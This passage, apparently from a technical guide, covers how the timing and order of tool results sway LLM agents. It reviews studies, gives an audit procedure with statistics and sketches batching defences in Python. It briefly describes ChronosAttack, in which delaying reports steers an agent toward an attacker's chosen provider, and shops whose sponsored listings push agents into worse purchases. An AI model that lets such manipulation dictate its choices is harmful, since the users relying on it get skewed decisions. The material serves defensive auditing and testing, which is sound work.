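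This comparison is only suggestive, because the agents decided what to open. The scoring also marked some answers wrong when they favoured the right name but mentioned the wrong one. Removing the cases Xiao and Yu found lowers Opus 5's error rate without a correct document from 43% to 37%.

The limit of three calls may explain why agents gave the wrong name after opening a correct document. After one search, an agent has two calls left, enough to open one document for each name. An agent that does this has one document supporting each name, while the model with all the evidence has three for one name and two for the other. If this explanation is right, the order of the results broke a tie, and part of the effect in the search condition comes from position rather than steering. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that the two conditions were not equally difficult.

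### How a first lead shapes later queries

A separate experiment by Xiao and Yu shows steering more directly. The user suggested a wrong answer, said they weren't sure and asked the agent to check. The agent could make up to eight tool calls and had a collection with three documents for each candidate.

The suggestion lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy by 43.5 percentage points, mainly by changing what the agent searched for. The share of its queries that contained the suggested name rose from 14% to 79%. Documents supporting the right answer appeared in its search results in 76% of runs without the suggestion and 20.5% with it. Qwen3-Next failed at a later step, opening the right documents much less often even though they still appeared in most of its searches. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 lost no detectable accuracy.

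The suggestion came from a user, not from a fast tool. The search engine also matched keywords, so any query with the wrong name tended to return documents about that name. But an early tool result could affect an agent in the same way. If the price arrives first and favours supplier A, the agent may search for "supplier A reliability" and get pages mostly about A.

Xiao and Yu also tried instructing the agent in its prompt either to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering or to open at least one source for each candidate it had seen. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

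| Model | Effect of the wrong suggestion | Then told to seek contrary evidence | Then told to read both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | +30.1 | +11.2 |

Telling agents to seek contrary evidence worked better than telling them to read both sides for every model here, probably because an agent can't read a side that its searches never found, though MiniMax got worse with either instruction. When told to seek contrary evidence, MiniMax opened documents for the right answer 7 points more often, yet its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. Xiao and Yu tested these instructions only against wrong suggestions from a user, so it isn't known whether they also reduce the effect of result order.

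An early result can also send an agent down a dead end. In a third experiment, Xiao and Yu gave agents a fabricated record of ten earlier searches and asked them to continue. The record either pursued a dead end or contained ten unrelated searches of about the same length. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search in 87% of runs after the unrelated searches, but in 23.5% after the dead end. Seven other models switched 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points less often after the dead end, and MiniMax showed no difference.

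### Stopping before the best evidence appears

Even an agent that searches in the right direction may stop too soon. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built simulated online shops in which exactly one product best met the user's request. Each task had two versions with the same products and prices, but only one version used common sales techniques, such as sponsored listings and rankings that favoured other products.

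In the hardest tasks, the shop had 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6 Sol, set to high reasoning effort, bought the best product in 90% of runs when the shop did not use the sales techniques. When the shop used them, the model stopped on the first page in all 50 runs and bought a product that met the basic requirements but wasn't the best.

Appearing early also affected how agents judged the products they saw. In a separate test, Li and colleagues moved one inferior product to a sponsored position near the top of the results. Agents then looked at it in all 60 runs, up from 45, and bought it in 48, up from 0. They had already looked at it in most runs before the move, so visibility alone can't explain the increase in purchases. But the sponsored label may have contributed, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of position.

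Another test is closer to the problem of slow tools. For one product, the search results showed only the basic version's price, and the agent had to open the product's page to see the price of the version the user needed. GPT-5.6 Terra, set to low reasoning effort, bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 runs, and each time it chose the one with the delayed price. An agent that sees a list price from a fast API but has to wait for the delivery charge could make the same mistake.

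Li and colleagues also tested a harness designed to prevent early stopping. It turns the user's request into a fixed list of requirements before the search starts, and gives the agent a tool for checking, before it buys, whether it has searched enough and whether any missing fact could change the decision. On the hardest tasks, the harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 0% to 80%. The checking tool alone raised it to 66.7% and the list alone to 6.7%, so most of the improvement came from changing when the agent stopped.

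Putting similar advice in the prompt, without the list or the tool, raised the rate to only 13.3%. On a set of easier tasks, the prompt made agents take almost as many extra steps as the full harness did but helped far less, so longer searches alone don't explain the improvement. These shops varied ranking and prominence, not speed, but a harness that shows the fastest results first creates much the same problem as a shop that puts its favoured products first if the agent stops after the first acceptable option.

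### Recovering from a bad first result

An agent that keeps searching can recover from a misleading start. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 300 questions that require facts from several pages, with up to eight steps for each. They scored answers by F1, which measures how closely the words match the correct answer, from 0 to 100.

| What the searches returned | F1 |
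|---|---|
| Correct pages throughout | 44.8 |
| One misleading page, then correct pages | 39.1 |
| No evidence | 22.3 |
| Related but wrong pages throughout | 9.5 |
| Pages unrelated to the search throughout | 4.7 |

One misleading first page lowered the agent's score by 5.7 points, but the agent still did much better than with no evidence. When misleading pages appeared throughout the search, it did worse than with no evidence. Later results may repair most of the damage if a fast but unreliable source only comes first, but they won't if that source keeps answering every query.

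Qwen2.5-7B is a small, old model, and the evidence about its recovery is mixed. In another test, Zhang and colleagues found that corrupting only its first search result caused a large share of the total damage, so its recovery may depend on how the first result misleads. GPT-4o, also an old model, did much better when only the first result was corrupted, but its performance still collapsed when every result was misleading.

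Cautious wording is not a reliable sign that an agent has discounted a bad source. Qwen2.5-7B was more likely to fail when it hedged more in its first step, because it often expressed uncertainty and followed the misleading evidence anyway.

To recover, an agent must also reach the later evidence. The agents in the largest shops never did, because they bought something from the first page. Similarly, a correct audit would not help an agent if it arrived after the agent had answered.

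### Why order mattered in one test and not in another

Xiao and Yu detected an order effect in only one model when all the evidence was in the prompt. But in ChronosAttack's stateless condition, where the model also read everything at once, reordering three reports moved Claude Sonnet 4.6 from never choosing cloud provider A to always choosing it. Differences between models can't explain this discrepancy, because both studies tested Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model showed any effect in Xiao and Yu's full-evidence condition.

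A likely explanation is that order matters more when a decision is close. This is an inference, since neither study compared close and clear decisions with all the evidence in view. The symposium question has a right answer, which three of the five documents support. Choosing a cloud provider means weighing reliability against risk and cost, and the prompt may not settle how much each should count.

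The additive model shows why this could make such a difference. Suppose an agent multiplies its log-odds by 0.8 before each new result, and reads an audit with a likelihood ratio of 2 and reviews with a ratio of 1/2. The two cancel out, so Bayes' rule gives 50%. The agent ends at 46.5% for A if it reads the audit first and at 53.5% if it reads the reviews first, so the order alone decides which supplier it picks. If the agent always reads a third result last, with a ratio of 20 in favour of A, it ends at 94.7% or 95.7% and picks A either way, even though swapping the audit and the reviews still changes the final log-odds by 80% as much as before.

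Some other evidence fits this explanation. In the largest shops, Li and colleagues asked for a product that was best on two preferences, such as low weight and long battery life, without ranking them. GPT-5.6 Sol never found the best product, so it had to choose among those it had inspected. It bought the one that was best on the preference mentioned first in 45 of 50 runs with one wording and in 41 of 50 with the order reversed. The order of the preferences in the request, which is different from the order of evidence, decided a trade-off that the user had left open. When Carletti and colleagues gave the models a reason to prefer one source by putting a newer timestamp on it, Gemma chose correctly in either order.

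Their tests with a tool's forecast are harder to reconcile with the idea that order matters more when a decision is close. The measurements pointed clearly to the right answer, so the decision should not have been close, yet order had an especially strong effect. A clear question can become a close one if the model gives a bad source too much weight. The effect of order probably depends on how close the decision is given the weight the model puts on each source, and a developer can't always judge that from the evidence.

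The design of the full-evidence test may also have hidden some order effects. Xiao and Yu controlled only which document came first and shuffled the other four. A model with a recency effect gives the first of five documents the least weight, so changing only that document would have little effect on the model's answer. At a multiplier of 0.8, the first document would count for 41% as much as the last. ChronosAttack, by contrast, moved a report from first place to last in its cloud decision.

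The models could also decline to answer, and Xiao and Yu counted that as not giving the wrong name. With a wrong document first, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the right name in 125 of 200 runs and declined in 75. With a right document first, it gave the right name in 141 and declined in 57. GLM-5 gave the right name in 60 runs with a wrong document first and 73 with a right document first. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they suggest that order may have affected whether a model answered at all, which can't be detected by counting only wrong names.

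An experimenter could test this explanation directly by keeping ChronosAttack's cloud decision and lowering provider A's reported cost in small steps until A was clearly the best choice. If the order effect depends on how close the options are, it should shrink as A's advantage grows.

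## Auditing an agent for dependence on timing

An audit tests whether the agent would have answered differently if its tools had responded at different speeds. Most benchmarks can't test this because they assume that tools respond correctly and on time, as *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) points out. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) combines repeated runs with injected faults, but a timing audit must also change the order of results while keeping their content fixed. The procedure below has six steps.

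### Step 1: Log what the agent read

For each tool result, the harness should record:

| Field | Why the audit needs it |
|---|---|
| Source, including the service a router chose | A different service may give different evidence |
| Arguments and full returned text | The developer can replay the result later |
| Issue time and completion time | They give the latency and the arrival order |
| First prompt that contained the result, and its position there | They give the presentation order |
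| Cache status, and when the source produced the data | They give the result's age |
| Timeouts, errors and retries | They show what the agent never received |

The log also needs the agent's final decision and the text from which the harness extracted it. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes problems with record-keeping in its study of 2,957 recorded runs of agents on simulated financial tasks. When the test program couldn't find a valid decision in the model's output, it saved a default label, such as "quarantine", and the records don't show which labels were defaults. An agent could therefore appear consistent because the program failed to read its answer every time. In cases where the decision varied, the program also overwrote the tool outputs with empty lists, so nobody could check what the agent had read.

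### Step 2: Choose tasks where order could matter

The main test set should contain tasks where the sources conflict or the choice is close. To find them, the developer can search the logs for requests where two tools supported different options, or run candidate tasks a few times and keep those where the agent's choice varies. Vague requests are also worth including. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found that agents' tool arguments matched less closely between repeated runs on ambiguous tasks (0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1) than on clearly specified ones (0.72).

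The developer shouldn't use order effects seen in a trial run to choose which tasks to audit. Some of those effects will be due to chance, so the audit will overstate the problem unless it uses fresh runs.

A set of difficult tasks can't show how often timing changes answers in ordinary use, so the audit also needs a random sample of real requests. It helps to add a few tasks where we know how order should affect the answer, such as one where a newer price replaces an older one.

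### Step 3: Measure the noise floor

The *noise floor* is how often the agent's answer differs between runs under the same conditions. If an agent picks supplier A with probability *p*, and B otherwise, two runs will give different answers with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 18% when *p* is 0.9 and 50% when *p* is 0.5, so the close decisions that are best for detecting order effects also have the most noise.

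The rate of disagreement between pairs of runs is a better measure than the share of tasks where all runs agree, because that share depends on the number of runs. Khatchadourian gives the example of an agent that returns one label 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Three runs all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs all agree only 43% of the time.

Results can vary very little between runs when the model only has to respond once. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran three models ten times on 150 tasks, each needing a single response with tool calls. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0. Only 0.7% to 2.7% of tasks switched between right and wrong across runs.

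Chen and colleagues also made four harmless changes to the prompts, such as removing extra spaces. They report that these changes moved results 11 to 58 times as much as repeated runs did. But this ratio compares two different things: the spread of an average over 150 tasks and the spread of differences on single tasks, which is naturally much larger. Their tables allow a fairer comparison, based on how often one run of a task was right and another was wrong:

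| Model | Same prompt | Two versions of the prompt (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2% | 3.5% |

The harmless changes clearly affected two of the models but not the larger Llama. No model's average accuracy differed by more than about 2 percentage points between versions. An audit therefore has to keep the formatting identical when it changes the order, and compare answers task by task.

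Agents that take many steps vary much more from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software repairs. An agent's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs, and setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation. With the model Devstral-2, at least one of five attempts succeeded on 76.2% of tasks and all five succeeded on 49.1%, so results were mixed on about 27% of tasks.

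Searches also vary when timing has no effect. Yagubyan ran six models ten times on 19 tasks with simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. The sequences of tools were 87% similar on average, but the match between arguments was only 69%, and fewer than 5% of final responses were identical word for word. The audit should therefore compare decisions and tool calls, not wording, and measure a noise floor for each.

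An agent can also reach the same decision while taking different actions. One agent in Khatchadourian's study made the same decision in every run on 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, the agent quarantined a faulty trade record in all three runs, but called the tool for escalating the problem to a person in only one.

### Step 4: Replay the same results in different orders

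In a replay, the harness gives the model recorded results instead of calling the tools. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses this method to compare models on past investigations. To test for an order effect, the developer keeps the same model and changes only the order of the results.

The replay must deliver results the same way the real harness does. If the agent normally reads them one at a time, it should do so in the replay and write new notes after each one. Reusing its recorded notes would carry the influence of the old order into the new one. The developer should also mix runs of the two orders at random, so that a change in the provider's model affects both equally.

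Bhardwaj (2026) warns in *AgentAssay* that some providers store responses to identical requests. In an order test, repeated runs in one order are identical requests, so stored responses would make the noise floor look too low, while runs in different orders would still vary. The audit would then find an order effect that doesn't exist. Bhardwaj suggests varying the temperature and random seed, but an order test must use the same settings for both orders.

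Existing replay tools may not be suitable for auditing the effects of order. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that replays some recorded steps and runs others live. The tool raises an error if the agent calls a replayed tool more or fewer times than before, but not if only the order of the calls changes. It also doesn't capture parallel tool calls. The paper suggests adding a check on the sequence of steps, which an order audit would need.

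Bhardwaj also states the expected result of such a test as a *permutation relation*, a rule about what should stay the same when something is reordered. For example, reordering retrieved documents should not change the facts in the answer, and reordering the list of available tools should not change the result of a task with a clear solution. The document rule extends naturally to tool results, but the developer has to compare the violation rate with the noise floor.

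AgentAssay doesn't show how often agents break these rules. Bhardwaj ran 750 trials labeled metamorphic analysis, the kind of testing that uses such rules, but reports only token counts, costs and latencies, pooled with those from other experiments.

### A worked example with 200 tasks

Suppose the developer has 200 tasks in which the price API and the audit database favour different suppliers. The developer replays each task three times, using one order twice and the other once, and chooses the repeated order at random. Each task then provides a same-order pair and a cross-order pair, which share one run.

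The answers differ in 16 of the same-order pairs (8%) and 40 of the cross-order pairs (20%). The difference of 12 percentage points is the estimated effect of order. Treating the two rates as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 19 points. Repeatedly resampling whole tasks would give a more accurate interval, because the pairs share a run.

The excess has a simple interpretation. If the agent picks supplier A with probability *p* in one order and *q* in the other, then:

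cross-order disagreement = *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

average same-order disagreement = *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)

excess = (*p* − *q*)²

An excess of 12 points could mean that order completely reverses the answer in 12% of tasks. It could also mean that order shifts the probability by about 35 percentage points in every task, since 0.35² is about 0.12. A small excess can therefore result from a large shift in the agent's probabilities.

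The developer also wants to know whether the agent favours the source it sees first. In 30 of the 40 cross-order changes, the agent followed whichever source came first. In the other 10, it followed whichever came last. McNemar's test checks whether such a split could be chance. According to MedCalc's *McNemar test*, it assumes that changes in both directions are equally likely, and its statistic is:

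(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10

The agent follows the price API in 20 more tasks when the price comes first than when the audit does, a difference of 10 percentage points. If order had no effect, a result this extreme would occur about 0.2% of the time (p ≈ 0.002), so the agent shows primacy.

Now suppose the 40 changes split 20 in each direction. McNemar's statistic is then zero, but order still changes answers, because 20% of the cross-order pairs differ and only 8% of the same-order pairs do. The agent favours the first source in some tasks and the last in others, and these tendencies cancel out in the statistic.

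To detect this, the developer can use the same test to compare the two kinds of pairs. Suppose the answers differed in both pairs for 6 tasks. Then 34 tasks changed only when the order changed, and 10 changed only when it stayed the same:

(34 − 10)² / (34 + 10) = 13.1

The chance of this is about 0.03%. An audit needs both tests, since one checks for any effect of order and the other for a consistent preference.

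### How many tasks to run

The required number of tasks depends mainly on how small an effect the developer wants to detect. *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* gives a formula that R. J. Connor published in 1987:

*n* = [1.96 × √*d* + 0.84 × √(*d* − *δ*²)]² / *δ*²

Here *d* is the share of tasks where the answer changes, and *δ* is the difference between the shares that change in each direction. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. In the worked example, 15% of tasks changed in one direction and 5% in the other, so *d* is 0.20 and *δ* is 0.10. The developer therefore needs 155 tasks. If *δ* were 0.05 and *d* stayed the same, the developer would need 626.

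Running more tasks is different from repeating the same ones. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise from a model's varying answers to one question from the noise due to the choice of questions. Averaging repeated runs reduces only the first kind. In an example with 164 programming problems, the gap between two models had to be 11 percentage points to be significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowered this threshold to 8 points, and averaging repeated runs as well lowered it to between 2 and 4.

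An order audit can use both methods, but even a thousand runs of one supplier decision test only that decision. That may be enough if the agent makes the same decision every day. For repeated runs of a single task, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimated that detecting a particular model upgrade would take about 21 runs of each version, and telling coding agents apart would take 39 to 113.

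### Which orders to test

Three results can arrive in 6 possible orders, five in 120 and eight in 40,320, so with more than a few results the developer has to test a sample of the orders. In reviews of software failures, the US standards agency NIST found that failures involving a sequence of events were usually triggered by whether one event had happened before another. This suggests testing every pair of results in both orders, which takes only two runs, one in any order and one in the reverse.

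But language models can also respond to a result's exact position, and reversing a list leaves the middle item where it was. A better sample for five results starts with the order ABCDE and rotates it to BCDEA, CDEAB and so on, so that each result appears once in each position. Adding the reverse of each order gives ten orders, which also include every pair of results in both orders. If one call depends on another, the developer should leave out the impossible orders.

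This sample is good for finding problems, but it doesn't show how often they occur in practice. To estimate that, the developer should draw orders from the logs in proportion to how often they happened. If the developer instead searches for the order that changes the most answers, they should retest that order on a new set of runs, because some of its measured effect will be due to chance.

Testing many pairs of sources separately also produces false alarms, which Bhardwaj controls with Holm's correction. With ten tests, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on until one fails.

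### Step 5: Delay tools while the agent runs

A replay can't show how timing would change the agent's searches. If the agent reads the audit first and asks a new question about supplier B, the recording may contain no answer. The developer therefore also has to run a test that delays tools while the agent is free to search. This test works best on a frozen copy of the data, so that only the timing changes.

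Each task should run under three conditions:

- Normal timing.
- Swapped timing, where the harness delays the fast source until after the slow one.
- Uniform delay, where every source is equally late and the order stays the same.

The uniform delay shows whether waiting alone changes the agent's behaviour, for instance by leaving less time before a deadline. All delays should be shorter than the tools' time limits. The developer should run the conditions in random sequence, as Vashagh did, and check the log to confirm that the evidence arrived in the intended order. If runs vary too much in length, the developer can instead release reports according to the state of the task, as Async-RBench does.

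*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes an experiment with ChatDev, a system of cooperating software agents. Delaying one model call by a second lengthened the whole run by an average of 48 seconds and a median of 14. The gap suggests that a few very long runs raised the average, and some of the increase may be ordinary variation between runs. An auditor should compare delayed runs with several undelayed ones before blaming the delay.

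The developer should compare the agent's queries, the sources it opened, where it stopped, and its final decision. If delays change the decision but replays don't, the likely cause is a change in what the agent looked up. If both change it, the position of the evidence in the context may be enough to explain the effect.

### The temporal robustness margin

Vashagh proposes summarising such tests with a *temporal robustness margin*, the largest delay or number of inversions that leaves the agent's decision unchanged under every feasible schedule. Nobody has yet measured it for a range of agents.

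Suppose the price arrives after 0.2 seconds, the reviews after 0.3 and the audit after 40, and that the decision changes only if the audit arrives before the price or the reviews. Delaying the price by slightly more than 0.1 seconds puts the reviews first but doesn't change the decision. The agent's margin is about 39.7 seconds, the delay needed to put the reviews after the audit, so ordinary network variation is unlikely to change the decision.

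But the margin covers only added delays. If the company starts caching audits, the audit could arrive first without any added delay, and the decision would change. A developer should therefore also report which changes of order matter. Vashagh's related proposal, a schedule-sensitivity profile, identifies them by testing the agent under different feasible schedules.

The definition also works only for an agent that always gives the same answer to the same schedule. A real agent's answers can vary even when the schedule stays the same, so "unchanged" has to mean that the variation across schedules exceeds this noise floor by less than a chosen limit.

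### Step 6: Test old and missing results separately

Old or missing results can rightly change an agent's answer, so testing their effects together with the effect of order would make the audit's findings impossible to interpret.

To test how the agent handles old results, the developer keeps the order and arrival times fixed and replaces one result with an older version. The two versions should support different decisions. The developer then runs the agent on the older version with and without the date the source produced it. If the agent relies on the old value even when it can see the date, the harness will have to refresh the data itself.

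To test how the agent handles missing results, the developer removes the audit from the prompt and compares two versions. One doesn't mention the audit, and the other says that the audit database didn't respond. A careful agent should treat that notice as a sign that evidence is missing, and might wait, try again or tell the user. An agent that recommends supplier A with equal confidence in both versions is ignoring the notice.

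An agent that handles one kind of fault well may still fail on another. *AgentCheck* (2026) places a layer that can alter tool responses between the agent and its tools. On average, five agent set-ups passed 86% to 100% of tests with faults in tool execution, depending on the fault, but only 42% to 52% of tests with faults in data quality.

### What production logs can show

Logs from real use show how often each source's results arrive first, how old cached results are, and how many results arrive after the agent has answered. The logs may also provide a natural experiment. When chance decides which of two similarly fast tools returns first, the developer can compare the agent's answers under the two orders.

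The comparison is misleading if whatever affects latency also affects the answer. Suppose that, for the agent that checks a supplier's finances in news and court records, hard questions slow down the news search and also make the agent trust the news more. In this invented example, order has no effect at all:

| Questions | First result | Cases | Agent follows the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | News | 900 | 30% |
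| Easy | Court records | 100 | 30% |
| Hard | News | 500 | 60% |
| Hard | Court records | 500 | 60% |
| All | News | 1,400 | 41% |
| All | Court records | 600 | 55% |

Across all questions, the agent follows the news 14 percentage points less often when the news comes first, but only because the news usually comes first on easy questions, where the agent relies on it less.

Server load can mislead an auditor in the same way, because busy hours bring different users and more timeouts as well as slower tools. And if the news search is almost always faster than the court search, the auditor can't tell from the logs whether the agent prefers the news results because they arrive first or because they are news.

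One remedy is to look only at cases where the two results arrived within about 50 milliseconds of each other, since the order is then close to random. The developer should check that question difficulty, time of day and cache use are similar whichever result came first. This method doesn't work for an audit that takes forty seconds, because its result never arrives at nearly the same time as a fast one.

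Bhardwaj argues that developers can test permutation relations on stored logs at no extra cost. For order effects, this works only if the logs contain comparable tasks in both orders. Randomising the order of results in a small share of real requests is more reliable. This also works for sources with very different speeds, provided the harness waits for both results before showing them to the agent. The test then measures only the effect of position, because the agent can't search after seeing one result and before seeing the other.

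### Pass, fail or inconclusive

Before the audit, the developer should decide how large an excess over the noise floor is acceptable. The right limit depends on how much harm a changed answer could do. The agent fails if the whole 95% confidence interval for the excess lies above the limit, and passes if the whole interval lies below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the developer needs to test more tasks. AgentAssay uses the same three verdicts for ordinary pass rates.

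With a limit of 5 percentage points, and again treating the rates as independent, four possible audits would end as follows:

| Tasks | Same-order changes | Cross-order changes | Excess (95% interval), in points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8% | 20% | 12 (5.3 to 18.7) | Fail |
| 100 | 8% | 20% | 12 (2.5 to 21.5) | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 8% | 9% | 1 (−4.5 to 6.5) | Inconclusive |
| 400 | 8% | 9% | 1 (−2.9 to 4.9) | Pass |

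With 200 tasks, an excess as low as 1 point isn't enough to pass. A test that finds no significant effect may have been too small to detect one. The developer should also set a limit on any consistent preference for the first or last source, and give separate verdicts for replays, live delays, old results and missing results.

Testing only easy questions is a common error. In the main comparison of testing methods in Bhardwaj's AgentAssay paper, the agents passed every task, so tests based on pass rates detected no changes. A method that compared patterns of behaviour, such as tool use and response length, reported changes in 86% of comparisons. Some of those detections may be false alarms, because Bhardwaj was still preparing experiments with deliberately introduced faults.

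An audit that looks only at final accuracy can miss the effects of timing, because gains and losses cancel out. It can also miss changes in the agent's actions, such as whether it alerted a person.

Some developers run the agent once in each order and count every difference as an order effect. In the worked example, this would give 20%, although 8% of answers would have changed even without a change in order. Others test one order this week and the other next week, so any model update in between looks like an order effect. A verdict applies only to the model and harness tested, so the audit needs repeating when either changes.

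## Batching evidence and other ways to reduce the effect

If an audit shows that an agent's conclusions depend on timing, the easiest remedy is usually to have the harness hold the results the agent needs for a decision and show them together in a fixed order. A tool's speed then no longer determines what the model reads first. This doesn't remove the model's sensitivity to order, and it can't undo a search that an early result has already narrowed, so some agents need further measures.

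### Batching in a canonical order

For the supplier decision, the developer and the harness would do the following:

1. Define the batch. The developer lists the sources the decision requires, here price, reviews and audit. If one call needs another's output, it goes into a later batch. The list matters because models often request one call at a time, and each of those calls would otherwise form its own batch.
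2. Hold the results. The harness starts all three calls at once and shows the model nothing until the batch is complete.
3. Set a deadline, so that one broken tool can't stall the agent forever.
4. Sort the results by a rule that doesn't depend on speed, such as the source's name and then the call's arguments. This has to be the last step before the harness writes the prompt, or a program that reorders documents for the prefix cache could undo it.
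5. Mark every late, failed or incomplete source in the place where its result would have appeared.

In Python, steps 2 to 5 could look like this, where `marker` writes a short notice in place of a result:

```python
async def run_batch(calls, deadline):
    tasks = {c.id: asyncio.create_task(execute(c)) for c in calls}
    await asyncio.wait(tasks.values(), timeout=deadline)
    results = []
    for c in sorted(calls, key=lambda c: (c.source, c.arguments)):
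        task = tasks[c.id]
        if not task.done():
            results.append(marker(c, "no reply yet, still running"))
        elif task.exception():
            results.append(marker(c, "call failed"))
        else:
            results.append(task.result())
    return results
```

At the deadline, `asyncio.wait` returns without cancelling the unfinished calls, so the harness must either cancel them or track them until they finish. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends the same two options and describes a harness that did neither. That harness reported that a command with a three-second limit had timed out, but the command kept running, completed its side effect and held up the agent for 45 seconds.

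An agent that retries such a call may repeat its effect. In *FinalityBench* (2026), a test of agents that handle payments, retrying with a new reference creates a second payment, while retrying with the original reference does nothing if the original payment has already gone through.

The markers should tell the model why a result is missing, because the sensible response depends on the reason.

| What happened | Marker | Sensible response |
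|---|---|---|
| The search worked but found nothing | "Audit database searched, no records for supplier A" | Treat this as evidence, though perhaps weak |
| The source is late | "No reply after 60 seconds, still running" | Wait, or answer provisionally |
| The call failed | "Audit database returned an error" | Try again or use another source |
| Part of the source answered | "Nine of ten parts of the index searched" | Treat the result as incomplete |
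| The answer doesn't exist yet | "Audit takes place next week" | Wait, since asking again won't help |

*FinalityBench* includes the last case. One of its tools reads the authoritative payment record and returns "unknown" until the payment has an outcome. Calling the tool again can't produce the outcome sooner, and each call uses up some of the time left before the customer cancels.

The harness should also show when each source produced its data.

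### What batching did in ChronosAttack

Vashagh tested batching as a defence against ChronosAttack's delays. A *barrier* with no deadline held all three reports, then presented them together in their natural order. Each model made each decision 15 times. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never chose provider A, the attacker's target. Gemini 3.6 Flash always chose A, and DeepSeek V4 Flash chose it in 3 cloud runs and 4 shipping runs.

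Vashagh attributes Gemini's result to its own preference for A, not to the attack, because Gemini also chose A in every control run without delays. The barrier stopped delays from changing the prompt for all four models, so the figures show how each model decides when it reads the reports in this order.

In the stateless runs of the cloud decision, moving the reliability report from first place to last made Claude choose A every time. A developer who always put the report last would have got the opposite decision from one who always put it first, and just as consistently.

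### Fixed or random order

Presenting evidence in a fixed order removes the influence of timing but can leave a constant position bias. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of models that score several documents in one prompt, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues write that fixing the order only selects one of the model's order-dependent outputs.

Putting the best source first doesn't solve the problem either. *Stable-RAG* (2026) gave models five documents and always put the one with the right answer first. The models' answers still varied substantially with the order of the other four.

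The alternative is a random order, which removes the bias but adds variation. Suppose the price API and the audit database favour different suppliers, the agent follows whichever it reads first 90% of the time, and the audit is right in 70% of these conflicts. (The figures are invented.)

| Order | Right answers | Two runs of one decision disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Price always first | 34% | 18% |
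| Audit always first | 66% | 18% |
| New random order for every run | 50% | 50% |
| Random order for each decision, kept when it is rerun | 50% | 18% |

The harness can compute the order of the sources from the decision's ID number. Over many decisions, each source comes first equally often, but rerunning a decision doesn't change its order.

A fixed order is best if the developer knows both which source is more reliable and which position the model favours. The favoured position can change with every new model. If the developer knows neither, a random order keeps the less reliable source from always being in the favoured position. Telling the model how the sources rank, as ContextPilot's notes do, can partly replace putting them in a particular order.

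For simple questions, the remaining bias may be small. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed one useful document at five different positions among 19 irrelevant ones and compared accuracy at the best and worst positions. In English, the gap was 2.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, both without extended reasoning. DeepSeek-V4's gap in Arabic was 6.2 points. But only one document held the answer, so the experiment mostly tested how well models find information, rather than how they weigh reports against each other as in ChronosAttack.

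### The cost of waiting

A batch takes as long as its slowest source. Suppose each source normally responds in 1 second but takes 30 seconds in 5% of calls, independently of the others. A batch of *n* sources then has a 1 − 0.95ⁿ chance of taking 30 seconds.

| Sources in the batch | At least one is slow | Average wait | Average wait with a 10-second deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5 s | 1.5 s |
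| 5 | 23% | 7.6 s | 3.0 s |
| 20 | 64% | 19.6 s | 6.8 s |

The delays also add up over a long task. An agent that needs ten five-source batches in a row will have at least one slow batch in 92% of its tasks. If the sources often slow down together, perhaps because they share a network, fewer batches will be slow. But a slow batch is then more likely to be missing several sources at the deadline.

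The harness can shorten the wait for a batch by starting the slowest call first and leaving out inessential sources. Meanwhile, the agent can do work that doesn't depend on the results, such as preparing the order form. Batching can also save money by reducing token use, as it did for eight of the nine agents in Async-RBench.

In this example, a ten-second deadline cuts the wait by more than half for five sources, but each source is then missing from 5% of batches. Real sources rarely have such similar response times, and this deadline would always exclude the supplier agent's audit. A deadline also lets an attacker keep the audit out of the decision altogether by delaying it long enough. For a source this important, the harness should not finalise the decision without it.

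Knowing what late results would have contributed helps in choosing a deadline. *Late but Valuable* (2026) examines a similar problem, in which a fallback replaces any model answer that misses the deadline. In one example, the fallback replaced a better answer under a short deadline but not under a longer one. The study keeps the late answers without acting on them. A harness can do the same with late tool results and later replay the decisions with them included. If the extra evidence almost never changes the decision, the deadline is long enough.

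### Provisional answers and reopened decisions

When an agent can't wait, it can give a provisional answer and name the missing source. A voice agent might say that supplier A looks better on price and reviews but the audit hasn't come back. The harness then needs a rule for whether to reopen the decision when the audit arrives.

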